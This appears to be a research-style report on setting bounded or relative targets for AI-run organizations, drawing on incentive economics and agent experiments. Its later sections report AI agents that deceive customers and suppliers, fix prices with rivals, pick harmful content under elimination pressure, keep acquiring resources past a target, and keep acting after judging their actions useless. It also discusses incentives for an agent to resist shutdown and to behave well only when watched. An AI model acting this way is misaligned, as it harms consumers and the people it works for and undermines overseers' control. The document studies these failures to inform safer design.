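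The corresponding step target is $95 + I$. With an outside index, the owner calculates $I$ from conditions such as snowfall and the holiday calendar, using past data on how they affect deliveries. With a peer index, $I$ is the other firms' average minus its normal level of 100, or $A_i - 100$. The peer-indexed target is then $95 + (A_i - 100) = A_i - 5$, which is the same as "no more than 5 behind the others' average".

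The table assumes an outside index that explains 80 percent of the variance of the common shock, an invented figure:

| Target | Variance of the score | Met in all weeks | Met when the shock is −10 | Met when the shock is +10 | Average shortfall (parcels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 95 | 125 | 67% | 16% | 99.9% | 2,400 |
| Moved by an outside index | 45 | 77% | 68% | 86% | 890 |
| Moved by a peer index | 31.25 | 81% | 81% | 81% | 570 |

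The outside index fits less well because snowfall and holidays don't capture other shocks, such as a fuel shortage or a rise in online shopping. To match the peer index here, it would have to explain about 94 percent of the shock's variance. With only two firms, 75 percent would be enough, because a single rival's results are a noisy measure of the shock. Even the imperfect index removes most of the problem, reducing the capacity needed to succeed in 95 percent of weeks from 113,400 parcels to about 106,000.

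Subtracting the index is right only if a shock adds or removes the same number of parcels for every firm. A storm that closes a tenth of the streets prevents about 20,000 deliveries at a firm delivering 200,000 parcels, and about 10,000 at a firm half that size. When the effect scales with size like this, the owner should divide by the index instead and express the slack as a percentage.

A shock can also change how much effort achieves. Magill and Quinzii (2006), in *Common shocks and relative compensation*, show that when a shock only adds to output, an agent's pay should always fall as its peers do better. But if good times make effort more productive, pay for high results should rise with the peers' results, since a high result in good times is then better evidence of hard work. Celentani and Loveira (2006), in *A simple explanation of the relative performance evaluation puzzle*, give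 an example with two managers. Effort raises a manager's chance of success by 20 percentage points in good times and 5 in bad times. The cheapest contract that makes a manager work pays 2.03 if both succeed and 1.95 if only that manager does. A manager who fails gets 1.00 if the other fails too and 0.91 if the other succeeds.

A capped target cannot reproduce the first half of that contract, because a firm that has reached the cap has nothing more to gain in a boom. The owner therefore loses some output in the weeks when extra work would produce the most, and better filtering does not prevent this loss.

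Sometimes the owner should keep the fixed target and pay for spare capacity instead of filtering out the shock. If the parcels contain medicine and patients need 95,000 of them even in a snowstorm, lowering the target to 85,000 excuses a failure that matters. Holmström makes a related point about oil executives, whose pay should depend at least partly on the oil price because they have to consider the price when they invest.

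### What company boards do about luck

The oil price is an excellent outside index for oil companies because it is public, volatile and beyond any one executive's control. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (Davis and Hausman, 2018) tests whether boards use it, with data on 78 US oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016. When the oil price raised a company's value by 10 percent, executives' pay rose by about 2 percent. The paper builds on a 2001 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who used the term "pay for luck" to describe their finding that oil executives' pay responded just as much to changes in company value caused by the oil price as to other changes.

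Bad luck did lower executives' pay somewhat. As oil fell from nearly $100 a barrel in January 2014 to just over $30 two years later, the chief executives of 30 large companies lost an average of more than half a million dollars each in yearly pay. But over the whole period, pay rose more when the oil price rose than it fell when the price fell. The effect was also stronger where more insiders sat on the board, which suggests that some executives influenced their own pay. Celentani and Loveira's model could explain the pattern without such influence, because in it boards reward success more in good times, when effort matters more. Davis and Hausman can't fully separate the two explanations.

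Shareholder-return plans are the most common attempt at a filter. Total shareholder return is the rise in a company's share price plus its dividends. A relative plan pays executives according to how their company's return compares with other companies' returns, nearly always over three years. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Colucci, 2025) found this measure in 58 percent of the performance-based share awards for chief executives of S&P 500 companies, the largest on the US stock market. Where the measure directly determines part of the payout, nearly nine in ten companies use a percentile rank. On the median scale, payment starts at the 25th percentile, reaches the target amount at the 50th and stops rising at the 80th.

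These plans are bounded, but as with other rank targets, not everyone in the group can meet the target at once, since only about a fifth can be at or above the 80th percentile. Thirteen companies pay the maximum only for ranking first, at the 100th percentile.

One-third of companies also limit the payout when their own shareholder return is negative, almost always to the target amount. Investors like this because it prevents large payouts when they have lost money. It also lowers the rank at which executives stop having more to gain, from the 80th percentile in a normal period to the 50th after a market fall. A fixed threshold, by contrast, puts the most pressure on executives in a slump. However, because the limit ends at zero, a highly ranked company with a return of −1 percent can greatly increase its executives' payout by getting just above zero, and the earlier evidence on bonuses suggests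 that some managers will find a way to do this.

The form of payment can undo some of the protection against common shocks. Timmermans (2024), in *Cash versus Share Payouts in Relative Performance Plans*, points out that a plan paid in shares exposes managers to the market again, because relative performance determines the number of shares but not the value of each share. An owner of an AI organization could make the same mistake by correcting the organization's target for a boom and then rewarding it with a share of the boom's profits.

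### A boom and a race look the same

The peer index has a more serious weakness for an owner who wants the firms to stop expanding. Write $K_j$ for the capacity of rival $j$. The average that the owner uses is

$$A_i = \text{average } K_j + C + \text{average } e_j$$

The rivals' average might rise from 100 to 110 because of a holiday rush, or because each rival added enough vans to deliver ten thousand more parcels. The index raises the firm's target from 95 to 105 in both cases. This is harmless in a holiday rush, because the firm's own deliveries rise too. But if the rivals have added vans, the firm still delivers 100, and its chance of meeting the target falls from 81 to 19 percent and stays there until it adds the same capacity.

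The owner can't tell from deliveries alone whether firms expanded or business was good. If the firm delivers 100 while its rivals deliver 110, perhaps the rivals expanded, or perhaps there was a boom and the firm did badly. If all five firms deliver 110, either business was good or all of them expanded. To find out, the owner needs other information, such as a count of vans or of running agents, and rivals may not want to reveal it.

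Rivals don't have to be aggressive for this to start. Suppose each firm wants to meet "no more than 5 behind" in 95 percent of weeks instead of 81. Its capacity then has to be about 4.2 above the others' average. All five cannot be above the average of the rest, so each keeps adding capacity to get there. With a slack of 9.2, level firms would already succeed in 95 percent of weeks. In general, for a desired success rate $p$ the slack has to be at least

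$$z_p \sqrt{V_e\,\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

where $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $p$, about 1.64 for 95 percent. A cautious firm with a fixed target wants more spare capacity than this example requires, but at some point it has enough. With a peer index and too little slack, it never does.

Ozdenoren and Yuan (2016), in *Contractual Externalities and Systemic Risk*, describe a similar feedback between owners. In their model, a shock multiplies effort, and pay depends partly on the industry average. Managers can protect themselves from the shock by matching the average effort. When owners expect a boom but can't measure it well, as with a new technology that lifts every share price, they tie pay more closely to the industry average. Each manager then works harder because the others do, and the industry ends up with more effort and more risk than the owners together would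 choose. When owners expect a slump, the feedback works in reverse. Ozdenoren and Yuan suggest weakening relative pay in booms and strengthening it in slumps.

An owner can take this to its limit by letting the index lower the target but never raise it:

$$T_i = \min(95,\ A_i - 5)$$

A firm that delivers 95,000 parcels has then done enough, whatever its rivals do. If it delivers fewer, it can still succeed by keeping up with them. The next table shows how often a firm with a capacity of 100 meets each target, before and after its four rivals each add capacity for 10,000 parcels:

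| Target | Rivals level | After the rivals expand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 95 | 67% | 67% |
| Outside index, both directions | 77% | 77% |
| Peer index, both directions | 81% | 19% |
| Outside index, downward only | 85% | 85% |
| Peer index, downward only | 90% | 70% |

With the downward-only peer index, the firm can lose its protection against bad weeks when rivals expand, but it is never worse off than with a fixed target. With the outside index, the firm also keeps that protection, because rivals' new vans don't affect the snow.

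This is the same one-sided treatment of luck that critics object to in executive pay, where a boom can make an executive rich. It harms the owner much less when the payoff is capped, because a boom can't lift the firm's reward above the maximum. The owner learns little in good weeks, when even a badly run firm succeeds, but can still compare the five results to decide which firm needs attention, without attaching any reward to the comparison.

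### Harming rivals, or agreeing with them

A peer index also rewards a firm for making its rivals do worse. With $n$ firms, each parcel that a rival fails to deliver lowers the rivals' average, and so the firm's target, by $1/(n-1)$ of a parcel. With five firms, making one rival deliver 4,000 fewer parcels lowers the target by 1,000, which helps the firm as much as delivering 1,000 more. Sabotage is the better investment if stopping a rival's parcel costs less than a quarter as much as delivering another one. With two firms, each parcel stopped lowers the target by a full parcel, and with 500 the effect is almost zero. The cap also weakens the incentive, because a firm that has already met its target gains nothing by harming a rival.

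A firm can lower its rivals' results by cutting its prices, which helps customers. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) estimates how much relative pay has this effect, combining data on more than 350,000 US executive pay contracts with a model of competition between listed companies. Compared with a world without relative pay, consumers gain about 0.1 percent and profits fall by about 0.1 percent. The effects are small partly because around 40 percent of the companies with relative pay in 2021 compared themselves only with broad stock indices. Undercutting one competitor hardly moves the S&P 500, so a broad index works more like an outside index.

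Firms can also do the opposite and agree not to compete hard. If all five deliver 50,000 parcels, a peer-indexed target falls to 45,000 and they all meet it. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, explain why relative pay is especially vulnerable to such agreements. It puts agents in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each works hard although all would be better off if none did, so they can gain a lot by agreeing to hold back. A successful agent can, for example, share its bonus with one that held back. A floor under the target, such as 80,000 parcels, limits how far an agreement can lower it, but also removes some protection in the worst storms.

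Owners of AI organizations have another reason to be careful with rivals' numbers. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested AI agents that could complete tasks only by sharing information, which they could do without any disadvantage to themselves. Some did badly, possibly because they habitually try to beat other agents even when nobody has asked them to. Hiding information about the other agents can help those models, but it can also remove signals that better cooperators use to coordinate. The study tested agents in one group, not rival firms, but an owner who uses a peer index could still give the firm only its adjusted target and keep the league table private.

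### Shared risks

The best argument against filtering is that a firm with protection against common shocks has less reason to avoid them. Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes (2018), in *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk*, develop this idea, which they trace to Holmström. Two managers each divide their firm's money between a project that resembles the rival's and one that is the firm's own. Both projects are equally profitable and equally risky. A manager's pay rises at a rate $a$ with the firm's own return and falls at a rate $b$ with the rival's. If $\psi$ is the correlation between the two similar projects, their equations imply that each manager puts a share

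$$x = \frac{1}{2 - \psi\, b/a}$$

into the similar one. Without relative pay, $b$ is zero and the money is split equally. With $b$ equal to $a$ and a correlation of 0.8, the share is 83 percent. The managers are safer because their results move together, but both firms are now more likely to fail at the same time.

The delivery firms could do this by moving all their parcels through one automated hub. Suppose the hub's day-to-day reliability lowers the standard deviation of each firm's own noise from 5 to 3, but its occasional breakdowns raise the standard deviation of the common shock from 10 to 15. The hub then increases the chance that the five firms together deliver fewer than 400,000 parcels in a week from 2.5 to 9 percent. Under the peer-indexed target, each firm's success rate still rises from 81 to 93 percent. Under the fixed target, it falls from 67 to 63 percent, so the firms would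 rather stay out of the hub.

No firm would join the hub first, because a firm alone in it meets the peer-indexed target in only 66 percent of weeks. Once the other four have joined, however, a firm that stays out also meets the target in only 66 percent of weeks. Albuquerque and colleagues find the same incentive in their model, where each manager invests more in the similar project as the rival does. AI organizations may start out already sharing a hub, since several could already run on the same model or cloud provider.

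Evidence from companies is mixed, and some of it contradicts the theory. Wruck and Wu (2022), in *Relative Versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decision-Making*, followed US companies that switched between absolute and relative pay plans from 1998 to 2014. After a switch to relative pay, companies became less like their peers. They bought more businesses outside their main industry, and measures of company-specific risk rose by as much as 34.8 percent. A switch to absolute pay had the opposite effect, and those measures fell by up to 19.8 percent. Wruck and Wu suggest that executives who have to outperform a group need to do something different from it. *Rocking the Boat* supports this explanation. It finds that companies whose chief executives are behind partway through a relative plan take more risk afterward than those whose chief executives are ahead, especially near the end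 of the plan.

*Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* links stronger competition among executives at US financial firms to more similar activities across firms and thinner capital buffers. The similar activities account for 30 to 50 percent of the link between this competition and risk to the financial system. The study measures competition by a gap in pay between firms rather than by relative pay contracts, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

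The form of the target probably explains some of the disagreement. An executive who has to reach the 80th percentile needs to stand out, whereas a firm that only has to avoid falling more than 5 behind is safest doing what everyone else does. A parity target with slack is attractive because everyone can meet it, but if this explanation is right, it is also the relative target most likely to encourage herding.

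An outside index is safer here too, because firms are excused only for shocks that the owner has listed. With an index based on snow and holidays, a breakdown at the shared hub counts against every firm that uses the hub, and joining the hub would lower a firm's success rate from 77 to 66 percent. The owner should therefore include only conditions that the firms can't choose, and leave out failures of a model, hub or cloud provider, even when these affect all the firms at once.

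## Do AI agents stop when they reach a target?

AI agents do not reliably stop when they reach a target. An agent trying to be certain of reaching its target can nearly always use more resources, and in experiments agents often continue after recognizing that they should stop. Designers have several partial remedies, and the one that has done best in tests does not let the agent decide when to stop.

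### Why 99 percent is not enough

An agent that earns 1 for reaching a target $T$ and 0 otherwise does best by making success as likely as possible. It looks like a satisficer, but it is really a maximizer of a probability. In the delivery example, the common shock and own noise together give a firm's weekly result a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 11.2 thousand parcels, so a firm with capacity $K$ succeeds with probability

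$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{K - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the chance that a standard bell curve comes out below the value in brackets. For a target of 95,000 parcels:

| Chance of success | Capacity needed | Gain from capacity for another 1,000 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 109,300 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 99% | 121,000 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 129,500 | 0.026 |
| 99.99% | 136,600 | 0.003 |

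Each tenfold cut in the risk of failure takes less additional capacity than the last. The first takes about 11,700 parcels, the second about 8,500 and the third about 7,000. If capacity is free, the firm never has a reason to stop adding it.

An agent that has reached its target may still have a reason to keep acting. If there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody miscounted, a recount, a few hundred extra deliveries or a friendly auditor would each make its reward slightly more certain.

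The incentive is stronger if the owner renews the target, because capacity that the firm buys once helps it meet every later target too. If the firm already has a 99 percent chance of meeting a weekly target, capacity for another 1,000 parcels hardly changes that chance, but over ten years it adds about 1.1 successful weeks.

A renewed target also gives an agent a reason to save. Take an AI-run shop that has to pay its owner $95,000 every year. It earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of about $11,200, and it can bank whatever is left. With nothing in the bank, it misses the first payment 33 percent of the time. With a reserve of $R$ thousand dollars, the chance that it ever misses a payment is at most

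$$e^{-0.08R}$$

where 0.08 is twice the average yearly surplus (5) divided by the variance of yearly earnings (125). A reserve of $50,000 brings the risk down to 1.8 percent, and $100,000 to 0.03 percent. So a shop that has earned its $95,000 by October has a good reason to keep selling until December. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from closing it, since a closed shop misses every later payment. The owner could collect the surplus each year, but the shop may then spend its cash on stock just before the collection. Giving the whole goal an end date is simpler.

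### Satisficers that really settle

A true satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, without checking whether another would be safer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that satisficers still tend to seek power, meaning they move to positions from which they can reach many outcomes. They do this even if they don't value power for its own sake, because a powerful agent has more ways to get a good-enough result.

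Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If the agent goes left, a ghost kills it, and if it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, and the agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. In four of the six possible orders, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the agent picks it half the time. In the other two, death is worth 0 points and the agent always survives, so no order makes it more likely to die than to survive.

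The general result concerns two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. A decision procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever its settings make it favor $A$, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it favor $B$. If $n$ different swaps do this and always produce different settings, then among all the rearrangements of any setting,

$$\#\{\text{settings that favor } B\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\text{settings that favor } A\}$$

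Suppose a delivery firm has ten plans that would reach its target of 95,000 parcels. Two use its present fleet, and eight begin with a large expansion. A satisficer that picks among the ten at random will expand 80 percent of the time, even though it doesn't need the extra vans to reach the target.

This argument counts possible goals, but designers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the tendency to seek power that arguments about AI catastrophe depend on. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained agent may not pursue the reward its developers used to train it. The theorem therefore doesn't predict what a particular firm will do. It does show that a threshold leaves the choice of method open, so an owner who cares about the method has to restrict it separately.

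### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to specify what probability of success is enough. An owner could tell the firm to choose any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of reaching the target, which takes capacity for about 113,400 parcels. A plan with a 99.9 percent chance is then rated no higher. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes goals of this kind, which set a minimum probability for each event the owner wants and a maximum for each event the owner wants to avoid. For example, the owner could require at least a 95 percent chance that the firm delivers 95,000 parcels and at most a 5 percent chance that it owns more than 60 vans.

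An agent told to find a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success can still end up maximizing if it tries to be as sure as possible that the plan really has that chance, by gathering evidence or adding a margin. The instruction also permits a plan with a 99.9 percent chance, unless the owner rules out the means that plan would use.

Another repair is to charge for resources. If each additional 1,000 parcels of capacity costs the firm $c$ (measured in probability of success), the best capacity is

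$$K^* = T + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

as long as $c$ is low enough for spare capacity to be worth having at all. At a price of 1 percentage point, the firm stops at 112,800. At a price a thousand times lower it stops at 140,200, so even a tiny charge is a strong brake. This depends on the bell curve, however. If rare disasters dominate and the chance of failure falls only with the square of the spare capacity, the same price cut multiplies the spare capacity by ten.

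The charge works only for resources on the owner's list. If a firm is charged for vans and computing power but not for customer data or political favors, it has a reason to collect data and favors.

A quantilizer restricts the method instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from an AI safety research institute, summarizes the proposal by Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, for example those that human managers would take, weighted by how likely the managers are to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected payoff and picks at random from the top 10 percent, or some other fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any harm

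$$\text{expected harm from the quantilizer} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{expected harm from the base distribution}}{q}$$

If human managers' plans do an average of $100 of unnoticed damage a week, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does an average of at most $1,000 a week, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most $10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may pick the one plan in a million that does enormous damage.

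MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition can hurt when, for example, a harmful scheme takes six steps in a row and a human manager would take the harmful action at each step one time in ten. The human completes the scheme one time in a million, but if the harmful action happens to fill the top 10 percent at every step, an agent that quantilizes each step separately completes it every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computation is probably not the main obstacle.

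The base distribution is the bigger problem for an AI organization. One objection to satisficers is that they might build a maximizer to do the work for them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer won't do this if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under its base distribution. But an AI organization routinely delegates to other agents. Human managers also like to expand their firms, so an agent that imitates good human managers could pursue the growth that the owner wanted to prevent.

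Dima and colleagues, whose group includes the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, drop maximization from the goal altogether. Their agent has an aspiration, which is a range that the expected total should fall into. Suppose a delivery firm aspires to between 94,000 and 96,000 parcels. With a single measure, the method works like this (the plans and numbers are invented):

1. For every action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still arrange afterward. Opening a new district allows 110 to 150 thousand parcels, and sending half the vans for maintenance allows 60 to 85.
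2. It picks one candidate action freely, for instance by lot. Say this is the new district, which overshoots. It then picks a counterweight on the other side of the aspiration, here the maintenance.
3. It shifts the aspiration just far enough to fit each action, and shrinks it if necessary. This gives 110 to 112 for the new district and 83 to 85 for the maintenance.
4. It chooses probabilities that bring the average back into the original range, with as much weight as possible on the free candidate. Here the new district gets 41 percent and the maintenance 59, since $0.41 \times 111 + 0.59 \times 84 \approx 95$.
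5. It draws an action, carries it out, and translates the aspiration to the new situation. Say it draws maintenance, and the week is equally likely to be calm (80 to 105 still possible) or stormy (40 to 65). Its aim of 84 was 96 percent of the way up the old range, so it now aims for 104 in a calm week and 64 in a stormy one, which average 84.

The last step is attractive for an owner who worries about slumps, because the firm lowers its aim after a storm. A firm maximizing its chance of delivering 95,000 would try hardest then. Since the choice of candidate in step 2 is open, the designer can also favor actions that resemble a known safe policy, or that leave the agent less able to cause disorder in its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, because that would bring back the extremes they are trying to avoid.

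The guarantee applies to averages. The firm in the example never aims for anything near 95,000 in a single week, and it opens a new district 41 percent of the time. The owner can add measures, such as the number of districts, but has to think of them first. The method also assumes a finite environment with known probabilities, in which no situation recurs. Rivals who react to the firm are hard to model this way. Preliminary experiments suggest reinforcement learning can approximate the method for a single measure, but today's AI organizations run on language models, which follow written instructions and habits from training.

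### Training models to win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of relative objectives for language models. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for candidates and write social media posts. In each round, a model wrote two messages about the same product, politician or news event. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the message they preferred, and the model then trained on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

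The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but not by much. Equal models would each win 50 percent of comparisons. Llama won about 56 percent in sales and 55 percent in elections after learning from the audience's thoughts, and Qwen won 57.5 percent on social media. People confirmed one of these results, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims. These figures are for the version that learned from the audience's thoughts:

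| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Across both versions of the training and five kinds of problem, rates rose in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 14.7 percent in one version and 28.9 percent in the other, even though Llama was winning more often. Winning an audience doesn't always require more deception. When Qwen was trained only on winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, but its win rate stayed almost exactly at 50 percent.

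Some of El and Zou's headline comparisons could be misleading. Their abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The general pattern still holds, but the study doesn't show how much of the harm came from competing, because El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on an absolute standard, such as convincing at least 12 of the 20 people. Such a model might also have learned to exaggerate.

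### An absolute score in a shared market

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, rivalry arises even though each agent has an absolute score, its own profit. Typically four agents run vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and loses its business after ten days of unpaid fees. The agents set prices, order stock, see one another's prices, and can trade or send emails, whereas most pricing experiments with AI sellers give them only the prices. The agents get no instructions to beat the others or on how to behave toward them.

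*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, with 13 models. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. An AI judge classified each email, and a program compared factual claims with the simulator's records. Of the emails, 12.6 percent were misaligned, most of them because of false claims. Every run included at least one misaligned email, and about three quarters of the agents sent one. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, invited a competitor to align prices at $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water.

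The figure excludes ordinary price cuts, which counted as competition rather than misalignment. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the email received was misaligned, and the odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. Either increase would raise a 10 percent chance of misalignment to about 15 percent. These are correlations, and Li and colleagues don't claim that scarcity causes deception. Models that earned more were no more likely to misbehave.

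The four agents were rivals because they served the same customers, so each could take profit from the others, and because their goal had no upper limit. A bounded target would remove the reason to compete for every last customer, but only if there were enough customers for all four to reach it.

More capable models have continued to collude in this setting. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an Arena test from June 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and it made up a cheaper offer while bargaining with a supplier. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

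Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it turned down collusion, apparently to avoid a possible penalty in the simulation. Owners should not rely much on such restraint, because it may disappear when the agent expects no one to check.

In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The drinks cost $1.50 each, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to win its rivals' customers. An agent that had already earned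 all the profit that counted toward its goal would have had no reason to seek those customers.

### When missing the target means the end

An agent can behave worse when its survival depends on reaching a fixed target. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models pick internet memes to post in a simulated market, where they earned points for popularity. Some of the memes were hateful or spread lies about real people. Under high pressure, the models were also told they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market. All ten chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent.

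Further tests suggested that the change came mainly from the threat of elimination, and less from the reward or the menacing wording. It appeared in the first round, before the models had lost anything. Six of the ten models had a lower return on investment under pressure.

The owner's target was already absolute and the models gained nothing from harm itself, so replacing a relative goal with a threshold would not have solved this problem. An owner can instead lower the stakes by letting an organization that misses its target continue with a smaller reward. A capped linear payoff does this automatically, whereas under a step payoff the whole reward depends on the last parcel.

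### One target, then two

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity at a target level instead of increasing it. The study used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model chose how much to add to a level that also moved at random. It received a small reward for every unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units off target, it received a penalty of 10 for every unit off target.

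With one level to control, both models mostly succeeded, and could even do nothing when the level was too high. With two independent levels, they sometimes kept one near its target and drove the other far above it. GPT-4o mini managed both for 41 steps in one run, then began adding to the second level at almost every step and ended with it 227 units over target. In another run, it ended 10,978 units over a target of 100. Near the end of that run, a step that earned a reward of 325 also brought a penalty of about 110,000, although the model could see its instructions and the history of earlier penalties throughout.

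A rational pursuit of reserves doesn't explain this, because the model was losing heavily by its own score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may copy their own recent actions, so that a few additions in a row lead to more. They also consider that models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity when a task becomes confusing. The study doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because its published examples are selected failures and some runs went well throughout.

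These results may not apply to current models, which are far more capable. But a real organization almost always has several targets. A delivery firm might need to deliver 95,000 parcels, keep a month's cash in reserve and answer complaints within a day. A test of whether the firm can stop should include all of these targets and run long enough for habits to form.

### Recognizing the moment and acting on it

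Newer models also have trouble stopping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool. Each agent had eight actions, enough to answer after several failed searches. In some cases the researchers broke the tool so it returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After each search they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful.

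The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

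The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions, or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so it was not obviously foolish to continue. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several ways of telling the agents more:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| State the number of actions allowed | The smaller models answered, but mostly on the last action |
| Double that number | They waited for the new last action and used about twice as many searches, with no more success |
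| Put a price on each search (0.05, against 1 for a correct answer) | The smaller models still waited for the deadline; Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever the evidence |
| State the rule "answer after five useless results in a row" | Some models followed it, and only partly |
| Let the program enforce that rule | Every model did better when the tool was broken |

In the last case, once the agent had judged five consecutive results useless, the software around it removed every option except answering. Haiku 4.5's average success rate across working and broken tools rose from 50 to 60 percent. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly stopped in response to the evidence without prompting.

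This matters for two of the repairs above. A charge for resources can be sound in theory but have little effect if it is only a sentence in a prompt. An agent may also treat a limit as an allowance to use up, as the smaller models did when the researchers doubled the number of actions allowed. If an owner tells a delivery firm that it may have up to 150 vans, the firm could acquire all 150 whether or not it needs them.

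Zhang and colleagues studied giving up on a source that doesn't work, which is a different decision from stopping after success. An agent that has finished its job might stop more readily than one still looking for an answer, because it has less reason to continue. Enforcing a stop in code should carry over to targets more easily than the study's failure rates. Once the parcel counter reaches 95,000, the program could refuse new orders for vans and new contracts until the next week. It would have to read the count from a source the agents can't edit, whereas the rule in the study relied on the agents' own judgments. It would control only the actions that pass through it.

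### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measured the effect of converting a relative goal into a bounded one, because none gave the same agents first one and then the other. El and Zou trained models to win but not to reach a standard. The agents in Vending-Bench Arena maximized profit, and those in BioBlue had targets but no rivals. The experiments show how agents behave under each kind of goal, but in different settings and with different models.

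A vending market would be a good place to measure it. Four AI organizations, each with several agents built on the same model, would compete for a simulated year with equal starting money. The researchers would assign one of these goals to all four at random:

- finish with the highest profit of the four;
- earn as much profit as possible;
- earn profit up to a fixed amount, beyond which nothing counts;
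- earn up to the same amount, with a program that blocks expansion once the organization gets there.

Researchers would use trial runs to choose an amount low enough for all four to reach by about midsummer, leaving half a year to observe what they do next. The comparison should include the goal of unlimited profit. Without it, a difference between organizations told to win and those told to reach an amount could come from either the rivalry or the lack of a ceiling. The instructions for each goal should be the same length and not mention honesty, and no organization should lose its business for missing its goal.

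The researchers would mainly measure new machines, borrowing, stockpiles and price cuts after the organization reaches the target amount, along with the share of misaligned emails. They could also ask each organization, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether it has met its goal, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results. The answer would help show whether an organization that keeps expanding has lost count or is expanding even though it recognizes that it has met its goal.

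An agent that keeps expanding after it reaches the target could still be protecting its success. To find out, the researchers would tell half of the organizations given the fixed target that their result is final and that later losses can't undo it. An agent that was building reserves only to make success more likely should then stop, if it believes the researchers. One that continues is probably acting out of habit or pursuing something other than its stated goal.

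The experiment would need a fair number of runs because emails from the same run resemble one another. If emails were independent, about 340 per goal would usually be enough to detect a fall from 12.6 to 6.3 percent. Li and colleagues' runs averaged 129 emails. With runs of that size, a modest correlation of 0.05 between emails in the same run would raise the requirement to about 2,500 emails per goal, or roughly 20 runs of one simulated year each.

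## Does a limit on the whole organization hold for the agents inside it?

An organization can exceed its limit even when every agent stays within its own share. If a manager divides a target among ten agents, each has a reason to build spare capacity, and the spare capacity adds up. Agents can also fail to pass the limit on when they hand work to one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

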